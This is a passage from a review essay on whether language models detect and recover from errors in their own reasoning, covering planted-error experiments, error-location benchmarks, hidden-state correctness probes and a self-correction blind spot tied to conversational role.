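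Another comparison in the same data is more favourable to the models. Under the same instruction but with a 95% rating, Llama wrote such words in 49.1% of continuations from a wrong step and Phi-4 in 17.0%, compared with no more than 4.5% from a correct step for either model. Llama, at least, often seems to have run into trouble after the error and reconsidered, even though its rating at the error had hardly changed. The wrong and correct traces came from partly different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a percentage rating after each step doesn't capture every error the models notice.

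These results matter for anyone who wants an outside checker to flag suspicious steps and insert doubt automatically. Suppose a flag raises the success rate by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ when the step is wrong and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ when the step is right. The flags help overall only if the share of them that are correct exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}.$$

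For Llama without the extra instruction, this threshold is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. With the instruction, it ranges from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral, although Phi-4's figure depends on a loss that was not statistically significant. False alarms also accumulate over a trace. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has only a 77% chance of passing five correct steps without flagging any.

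Training might teach a model to tell justified doubt from unjustified doubt. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model solve a problem and then face a critic, which points out the mistake if the solution is wrong and invents one if it is right. The solver is not told whether the criticism is valid, and it earns a reward for correcting a wrong solution or keeping a right one. Wang, Li and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B judges individual steps better after this training, in a test limited to problems it can already solve.

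### Recovering from planted mistakes

Other experiments give a more optimistic picture. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model then planted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text. In another version, all seven continued from openings that a different model had written. The results on grade-school problems were as follows:

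| Model | Correct with no planted error | Correct after an error in its own opening | Correct after an error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

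R1 lost only 7 percentage points when the error was in its own opening. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are not reasoning models, still solved over 40% of the problems. The smallest models mostly carried the error through to the end. These results conflict less with Theron's than they first appear to, since models of a similar size did badly in both studies.

QwQ, though a reasoning model, recovered much less often from another model's opening than from its own. R1 did well with both. Silver and colleagues read QwQ's continuations and found that its usual self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing. Its recovery therefore seems to depend on writing habits that an unfamiliar opening doesn't trigger.

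These scores measure recovery, which can happen without awareness of an error. A model may recompute a quantity later and never use the altered figure. Silver and colleagues found both silent corrections like this and explicit ones.

The planted errors may also have been easy to spot. In one example, the problem gives overtime pay as 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated the pay using 1.5, then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and corrected itself. It could find that error by rereading the question, whereas catching an arithmetic error such as 17 × 4 = 78 requires redoing the multiplication. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the models would probably not have made most of the planted errors themselves, which could make recovery artificially easy.

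Even when a model can recognise a problem in its reasoning, it may not act on it. Yang, Lee and colleagues studied smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, using whole passages of bad reasoning instead of single errors, in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). Some passages rambled without content, some addressed an unrelated or slightly altered question, and some addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer.

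When researchers asked models whether a passage was helpful, most did well except when the passage was a wrong solution. They recognised wrong solutions substantially less often than they solved the same problems from scratch. This is partly because the researchers told them not to solve the problem while judging, and redoing the work is one of the main ways to discover that a solution is wrong.

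The researchers then placed the same passages inside the models' own unfinished reasoning. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, including the unrelated ones that the models had easily identified when asked. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with wrong solutions, but accuracy remained well below what the models achieved when solving the problems from scratch. The models could therefore monitor for unrelated passages when asked, but they still failed to control their reasoning when those passages appeared in it.

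### Does "wait" follow a real mistake?

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark each point where a trace reached a possible answer. They call the text between one marked answer and the next a reflection. People who checked 100 traces judged 94% of the marked answers correctly extracted.

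Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, or with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because most of their answers were already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and it reflects once per problem. If it fixes one in ten of its wrong answers, only 2% of its reflections correct an answer. The share of wrong answers a model fixes is a better measure of whether it notices errors than the share of reflections that fix something.

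Even so, several findings by Kang and colleagues suggest that much of this checking is habit. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The researchers also trained two instruction-tuned models on traces that contained either one or six possible answers. Training on the six-answer traces made the models 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average than training on the one-answer traces, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

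This analysis leaves out corrections made before the first answer. If a model writes 78, then "wait, that should be 68", and then reaches 408, Kang and colleagues count all of it as ordinary forward reasoning. Corrections during the first solution could be more common, and *FoE* (2026) gives some reason to think they are at least more genuine. In that study, researchers inserted messages into reasoning traces to signal that an early step was wrong. Models truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases during the first solution, but in only about 5% during later solutions. In those later solutions, they changed some wording but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases, and refused to correct the error in 31.1%.

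Those figures measure how models respond to a warning from outside, so they don't show that the models would have found the errors alone. But they fit with Kang and colleagues' results, which suggest that once a reasoning model has settled on an answer, "let me check" is weak evidence that it has noticed anything wrong. To find out whether a "wait" before that point is better evidence, researchers would have to compare how often it follows wrong steps with how often it follows correct ones.

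### Where an error appears and where it began

Suppose the model that reached 418 adds a fourth step to check its work. It divides 418 by 24 and gets about 17.4 instead of 17. The mismatch comes from an error in step 2. If the model then writes "wait", it has noticed that something is wrong but has not yet located the mistake. It might redo the addition in step 3, find nothing wrong, and accept 418.

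Error-location benchmarks test whether a model can find the step where the error began. The ProcessBench set from Zheng and colleagues contains 3,400 solutions, and a model must either name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses their scoring method, which combines accuracy on faulty solutions, $a_f$, with accuracy on correct ones, $a_c$:

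$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}.$$

A model that approves every solution has $a_c = 100\%$ and $a_f = 0$, so it scores zero, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. Many solutions have their first error within the first few steps, so a model can sometimes find it by guessing an early step.

Reasoning models did relatively well on this benchmark from the start. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that in early results QwQ-32B-Preview rivalled GPT-4o but did worse than OpenAI's o1-mini. More recent scores vary widely. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that read each of 400 grade-school solutions from the benchmark once and gave a verdict. Qwen2.5-32B found the exact first error in 45.9% of faulty solutions and passed 98.5% of correct ones, for an $F_1$ of 62.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2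 found the first error in 80.7% of faulty solutions but raised false alarms on about a fifth of the correct ones.

Long traces are harder to check. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of errors in the long traces of reasoning models similar to o1. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite DeltaBench and ProcessBench as evidence that the earliest error is hard to locate, even for strong checkers.

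They argue that part of the difficulty comes from checking each step only against what came before. A wrong step can look plausible at that point and cause visible trouble only later, so a checker that reads forwards may blame a later step for the error. Their method checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can properly build on it. When something looks wrong, the method lists possible origins of the error, rewrites each one in turn, and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.

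A perfect checker would not need the second question, because a first error by definition does not follow from the text before it and so can be detected as soon as the model writes it. Looking ahead helps because real checkers miss some errors. On the grade-school solutions, the method found up to 5.8 percentage points more of the first errors than a forward-only checker did, though it found no more with Qwen2.5-32B. The advantage was larger on medical reasoning with planted errors, at 8.4 to 14.7 points, but the method also wrongly rejected more correct solutions. On sums in which each number depends on earlier ones, forward checking did slightly better than the method on the shortest problems (99.4% against 98.4%) and clearly worse on the longest (46.6% against 56.5%).

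*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures the distance between an error and the step a model identifies as wrong, which it calls the reflection delay. The paper reports this delay for Qwen-3-4B on arithmetic and equations with one planted error. In a fair share of cases the delay was zero, and long delays were rare. But the problems were short and highly structured, and the model had been told to look for an error. A model working through its own solution gets no such instruction and no notice that there is an error to find.

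### How far the results from small models reach

The findings come from four instruction-tuned models of up to 14.7 billion parameters, which gave their confidence as percentages while they worked. Theron cautions against extending the findings to models with 70 billion parameters or more, or to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

The existing evidence makes it hard to predict what would happen with larger models. Phi-4 was the largest and most accurate model in Theron's study, and its ratings were the flattest. In Silver and colleagues' study, larger models generally recovered from planted errors more often. However, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ beat ordinary models more than twice its size when it continued from its own opening, so training probably matters as well as size. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better than smaller ones in the same family at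 identifying most unhelpful passages when asked. But the larger models were also more likely to carry on with a short unrelated passage when it appeared in their own reasoning.

R1's recovery rate of 89.3% is the best evidence here that a large reasoning model can overcome an error partway through a trace, though R1 dates from January 2025 and the errors were planted. In Theron's validation of the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from 2026, located 85% of first errors exactly. Having a reference solution certainly helped, but it does not make the task trivial, since *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found models unreliable at locating errors in students' work even when they had the solution. Opus 5.5 was also reading other models' finished traces and had been told to find the earliest mistake. Its score shows that it is good at checking, but does not show whether it would catch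 a mistake of its own while still writing the solution.

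## Signs of error inside the model that it does not report

The confidence ratings in Theron's study were flat, but a model could still register an error internally without expressing it. Researchers look for such errors with correctness probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is wrong.

### Building a correctness probe

Yuan and colleagues followed the recipe described earlier, using one solution to each of 100 competition mathematics problems and labeling each solution only by whether its final answer was wrong. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations from each of several layers and kept the layer that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the classifier on four fifths of the solutions and scores it on the rest. They then tested the resulting classifier on 200 new problems.

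Testing on new problems matters because a layer has far more activations than there are training traces, so a classifier can easily fit coincidental patterns. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation only.

### What the probe found

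The most closely studied model was Qwen2.5-3B. On the 200 new problems, five ways of predicting whether its answer was wrong compared as follows:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the trace | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Probability of the tokens the model wrote | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. In one example, the question is how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. The model multiplied the daily total by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the trace a 93% chance of being wrong. Of the wrong traces, 65% had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 50%.

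Yuan and colleagues describe this as the model concealing what it knows. That is a strong claim, because the model does report some doubt. Its stated confidence stays at the top of the scale but still separates right from wrong answers better than chance.

They also trained a probe on the activations at the end of the first step. It reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read only the text of that step. They conclude that the activations contain information about failure that the text does not.

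This comparison has two problems. First, the sample is unclear. One table gives the 0.787 for 89 traces and another gives it for 200. In the table with 89 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and the probe at the end of the trace scores only 0.800. Second, the text classifier works from word frequencies, so it cannot detect that 17 × 4 = 78 is false, even though the error is in the text.

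A better text classifier makes the gap with the probe much smaller. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier eleven features of each complete trace, such as how often it backtracks and where the final answer appears. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe's was 0.81 for both.

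### Four failed attempts to use the signal

If a model's activations indicate that it is making an error, researchers might be able to use those activations to improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues tried this in four ways on Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They first tried steering. The probe's weights define a direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ in the space of activations, along which the error score rises. While the model was writing, they subtracted the part of its activations that lay in this direction:

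$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes that part, and larger values reverse it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, but fell to 47% at the strongest setting. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64%.

Next, they generated up to twelve attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With twelve attempts, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy this way, against 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. For the 7B model, choosing by the probe's score was slightly less accurate than picking at random (70% against 72%).

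The third method was to ask the model to revise its solution. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points for both models. Even when the researchers asked for revisions only where the answer was wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point.

Finally, they copied activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem, a technique called activation patching. An equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. One variant, subtracting the error direction, looked promising because it raised the 7B model's accuracy on these problems from 33% to 47%. However, all the 7B percentages in this test match fractions of 15, so the gain may amount to two problems.

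Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it indicates errors but can't correct them. I put less weight on the patching result than they do, because activations also encode what the text at that point is about, and overwriting them could ruin an attempt whatever role the error signal plays.

The four tests also measure only accuracy, not whether a model uses the signal in other ways, such as writing "wait" or lowering its stated confidence. The failed revisions contrast with Theron's finding that planted doubt helps, but Theron planted the doubt directly after the wrong step. The request to revise came after the whole solution and did not point to any step.

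Choosing among twelve attempts is a different kind of test because the model doesn't have to use the signal. The probe only has to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. If its AUROC for that were close to 0.95, choosing with the probe should have easily beaten choosing the most common answer.

### A detector of errors or of hard problems?

The probe learns from final answers, so its output is an estimate of whether the attempt will fail. Subhnil and colleagues prove a version of this for probes that learn to predict the final outcome from every step of a trace. With unlimited data, the best such probe outputs

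$$E[Y \mid \mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t$ are the activations up to step $t$. This is the chance of success given the attempt so far, much like the quantity that Hathidara trained models to state. It can be low because step $t$ is wrong, or because the problem is hard and nothing has gone wrong yet.

A signal at step 1 therefore isn't good evidence that the model has noticed an error, since it may not have made one yet. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in probe score between right and wrong traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, which is closer to what error detection should look like.

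Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two average error scores divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means that wrong attempts had higher error scores on average.

| Model | Problems with both right and wrong attempts | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
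| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for the first four models, which doesn't match its table. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 and a $d$ of 0.13 to about 0.54. So Qwen2.5-3B, with a pooled AUROC of 0.953, probably has a within-problem AUROC nearer 0.65, which agrees with the within-question results in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

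The last model in the table is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Its pooled AUROC was 0.852, but its right attempts had slightly higher error scores than its wrong ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues suggest that there were too few suitable problems to find an effect, although they had one fewer for Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't show whether the reasoning model's activations distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones.

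Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, give some reason to think that reasoning models' activations carry signs of error. Without training a probe, they averaged the activations over blocks of 500 tokens and measured how these averages moved during a trace. In correct traces, the activations tended to travel more directly from start to end. Three measures of this movement had average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 across three reasoning models. Using the measures to choose among several attempts at a question improved accuracy by 2.6% on average over taking the most common answer. The question's difficulty alone is hard to credit for this gain, since it is the same for every attempt. Trace length could explain some of the gain, because one measure adds up the movement over all blocks and another divides by the number of blocks, so both tend to favour short traces.

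### Probes on reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach several possible answers in one trace, so researchers can test a probe at several points. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces wherever the model wrote a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and used another model to extract and check the answer in each part. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the activations at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was correct. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 across six models and four sets of problems, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on a hard mathematics competition.

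A probe on the model's activations could predict whether a part of its reasoning would reach the right answer before that part was finished. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the part and 79% at the end. A probe on an instruction-tuned model did much worse than one on a reasoning model built from the same base, so training on long reasoning traces may strengthen the signal.

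Zhang and colleagues then used the classifier to stop the model's reasoning once it rated an answer likely enough to be correct. With a threshold of 0.85, an 8-billion-parameter model used 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether their answers are right but don't make full use of it.

The savings show that the models keep working when they could stop. But a score that reflected only the problem's difficulty would also save tokens, because it would stop the model early on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right. Stopping early also reduces accuracy only slightly because, as Kang and colleagues found, most checking after the first answer leaves it unchanged.

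In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a larger reader, called Gnosis, with about 5 million parameters. Its inputs are the final layer's activations across the whole response and the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained it on answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, leaving the language model unchanged.

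On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. For the smallest model, Gnosis scored 0.95 and a classifier that read only the final answer token scored 0.86, so the rest of the response contains useful information. Gnosis was almost as accurate after reading 40% of a response as after reading all of it. But the researchers tested it on one solution per problem and did not compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so these scores, like the 0.953, may partly reflect how difficult the problems were.

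Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a self-awareness mechanism. But the language model never receives Gnosis's score, so any awareness would belong to the two programs together.

### Finding the wrong step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) labelled steps as correct or incorrect in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to logic expressions, arithmetic and grade-school word problems. They then tried to identify the wrong steps with a linear probe on each step's average activations. The probe did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 respectively.

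Zhao and colleagues detected wrong steps better when they used a more detailed picture of the computation. They replaced parts of the network with approximations made of simpler, more interpretable features. For each step, they then drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the next token. A classifier trained on properties of these graphs, such as their density and the number of active features, had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.70. Information about wrong steps therefore seems to have been present, but in a form that a simple probe could not read. They also report correcting some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which suggests that some errors can be fixed from inside the model, although these tests were exploratory.

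*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) shows that simple probes can work on a narrower task, the addition of three-digit numbers. The probes could decode both the model's answer and the correct answer from its activations, even when the model's answer was wrong. Error detectors built on these probes were over 90% accurate, and they also worked on word problems that needed only addition. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps improved its accuracy and made few correct steps wrong. This result is more encouraging than those from revising whole solutions, and much closer to awareness of a particular error.

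Long reasoning traces are harder to study. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which an attempt becomes unrecoverable. They had the model continue from various points in a wrong trace and counted how often it reached the right answer, to estimate $V_t$, its chance of success from step $t$. The attempt becomes unrecoverable at the first step where neither $V_t$ nor any later value exceeds 10%. This may not be the step with the first error. For example, if a model writes 17 × 4 = 78 but usually catches the mistake when it checks its work, the attempt is still recoverable after that step.

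The main probe, trained on final answers, did worst on the failures that a single step seems to have caused. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a better-than-even chance of being right to 81% of the attempts that became unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of the wrong attempts that stayed recoverable throughout. A probe that used the same activations but a different training procedure reversed this ordering, so the problem may lie in how the main probe was trained.

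Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model to find the unrecoverable step directly. In all ten runs, the probe did no better than a rule that used only the length of the trace. Averaging several probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. The researchers suspect that their labels were too noisy because they used only a few continuations to label each step. The activations may still contain the step's location in a form that these probes did not recover.

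### A check that runs too early

Probes show what information a model has, but not how it checks a calculation. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Validation Gap*, using four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They asked the models whether short solutions involving a sum such as 5 + 8 were valid.

The models often spotted an error when the sum and the final answer disagreed, as when a solution gave 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluded that Jane had 13 apples. They mostly failed when the same wrong number, such as 16, appeared in both places. Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only 12.4% of these cases correctly, even though it always got the sum right when asked to complete it.

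The researchers traced this to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Certain heads in the middle layers compared the digits of the two numbers, so a solution that repeated a wrong number passed the check. Replacing the activations of just six such heads substantially changed the model's judgments.

A linear probe could recover the correct sum only from the higher layers. The comparison took place in the middle layers, which can draw only on activations from the layers below them, so it happened before the correct sum was available. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on solutions with the repeated error improved by around 81%.

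This is strong evidence that a model can have the information it needs to detect an error and fail to use it. The errors were planted and the sums were very easy, so larger models may well not have this particular problem. The finding also suggests why written checking can help. Once the model has written the correct sum in the text, the middle layers can compare it with the earlier number.

Other models do use an internal check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine given numbers to reach a target, using the same method as DeepSeek-R1. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general R1 model, but the evidence that disabling them stops verification comes from the specialised model.

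### From a readable signal to awareness

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the model knows it has made a mistake. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model's activations contain information that a particular step is wrong.
2. This information affects what the model does next.
3. The model can report it.

The first premise is easy to satisfy if any information about the error counts. The text "17 × 4 = 78" contains everything needed to find the error, so activations that encode the text do too. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they can't do much of the checking themselves. With linear probes, the evidence is good for errors in simple addition and weak for errors in reasoning steps in general. There is much stronger evidence that activations predict the failure of a whole attempt, but a good part of that signal reflects how hard the problem is.

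The signal also differs between subjects. When Yuan and colleagues applied a probe trained on mathematics to multiple-choice science questions, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues found that probes trained on mathematics transferred poorly to logic puzzles. If models had a general sense of having made a mistake, these probes should have transferred better.

The second premise does not follow from the first, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges about its own probes. The experiments on attention heads support the second premise, but only for fairly simple checks in small or specialised models. Nobody has shown that the signal behind the 0.953 result affects what Qwen2.5-3B writes, though the four failed interventions don't show that it has no effect.

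Stated confidence and P(True) both predicted errors better than chance, which gives the third premise some support. But those scores also mix easy and hard problems, so they may reflect a general sense of difficulty. Theron's models rated every step but reported almost nothing at the step where the error occurred.

A model can have some awareness of its errors even if not all three premises hold. If the first two hold, it can correct a mistake even if it can't report it. If only the first holds, the researchers' classifier detects the error using data from the model, but the model itself does not detect it.

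Even all three would not establish privileged access, because another model might get the same information by reading the text. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a version of Gnosis on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and used it to judge mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the version trained on the larger model itself.

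## Does a model check itself, or just check text?

A proofreader can find the error "17 × 4 = 78" in a stranger's homework without knowing anything about her own mind. A language model that marks step 2 of the 418 trace as wrong may be doing the same. If it treats its own steps exactly as it treats anyone else's, having written them doesn't help it find errors.

A model also has no separate memory of having written 78. Its activations depend on its weights and on the text so far, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Apart from rounding differences, its activations are the same when it reads a trace in its own turn as when it wrote that trace. But those activations may carry information that the text doesn't show, such as how close the model came to writing 68.

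### The same error in two turns

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error when it appears to be their own. It put the same wrong text in either the user's message or the model's own turn, then let the model continue. In one example, the text gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the error is in its own turn.

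Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A_{\text{model}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn and in the user's turn. If a model recovers from 20% of errors in its own turn and 60% in the user's, its blind spot is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The comparison separates a model that lacks the knowledge to fix an error from one that has the knowledge and doesn't use it.

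Across 14 open models that are not reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Their average accuracy on the three sets of errors was as follows:

| | Trivial questions | Errors planted in grade-school solutions | Real model errors in harder solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

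Larger commercial models had the problem too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% of those in its own.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed. However, every test item contained an error, so the results can't show whether "Wait" would also make models abandon correct answers, as Theron's planted low ratings sometimes did.

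The blind spot could also arise because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas the model can simply stop after a finished answer in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that this design changes the speaker and the position in the conversation together, so he limits his claims to conversational role and makes none about authorship. He is right to do so, because in most of these cases the model had not written the error in either condition.

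Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of examples for instruction tuning, the typical example contains no words that could signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples were not mathematical.

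On the grade-school solutions, this training raised Llama's accuracy on errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the improvement in the ratio. Reasoning models, which learn from long traces full of corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

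$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{\text{model}} - \mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right).$$

Tsui calls $\mathbf{d}$ the conversational-role direction. When the model's turn contains an error, subtracting three times $\mathbf{d}$ from the activations at one layer makes them more like the activations for an error in the user's turn. This raised Llama's accuracy on the grade-school solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length had no effect. The direction also worked on Llama's other two sets of errors, although he had calculated it from the grade-school solutions alone. "Wait" barely moved the activations along $\mathbf{d}$, so it seems to work differently.

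These models therefore represent whose turn a text belongs to, and this affects whether they correct it. They check text less closely when it is marked as their own, which is the opposite of what self-awareness should produce.

### When the error really is the model's own

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is zero for these errors by definition, so he measured only how often a model reached the right answer when the error appeared in the user's turn. The rate ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and the type of error.

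This is much lower than the rate for planted errors. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer for 89.5% of the errors planted in grade-school solutions, but for only 12.5% of its own errors on the easier half of ProcessBench. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 65.2% and 12.4%. The problems were different, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. Even so, models of this size seem to miss most of their own errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, and only a few because the errors are in their own turn. The models might have corrected some of those few just by trying the problem again, which Tsui did not test.

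A small study of a larger model also found little benefit from hiding where a text came from. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece either with the full history of how it was produced or in a fresh session containing only the finished piece. Song scored the reviews by $F_1$, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were correct.

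The fresh review scored 28.6% and a single review with the full history scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review with the full history did worse, at 21.7%. The first version of the study reported that the fresh review had a clear advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after finding that it came from one run and excluding another run with unverifiable records.

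### Own traces and other models' traces

If a model has special insight into its own reasoning, it should judge its own traces better than other models' traces. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four large open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took finished traces, either the model's own or another model's attempt at the same problem, and altered half of them. They then placed each trace in the model's turn and asked whether the trace had been changed.

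On questions from a broad academic test, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own traces than changes to other models' traces. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 were slightly more accurate on other models' traces.

Napa and colleagues then told each model how they had altered one step of its own trace and asked which step it was. When they paraphrased or deleted a step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits. When they inserted an irrelevant step, accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 89.5%. An irrelevant step would stand out to any reader, but a paraphrased step is still correct, so a model can find it only by knowing how it would have worded the step itself.

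A paraphrase is not an error, so failing to notice one does not show a lack of error awareness. In a more relevant variation on the experiment, the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but did not follow from what came before, which is close to being an error. The models' accuracy at telling altered traces from unaltered ones dropped well below chance. They seem to have been good at noticing text that looked out of place but bad at checking the logic.

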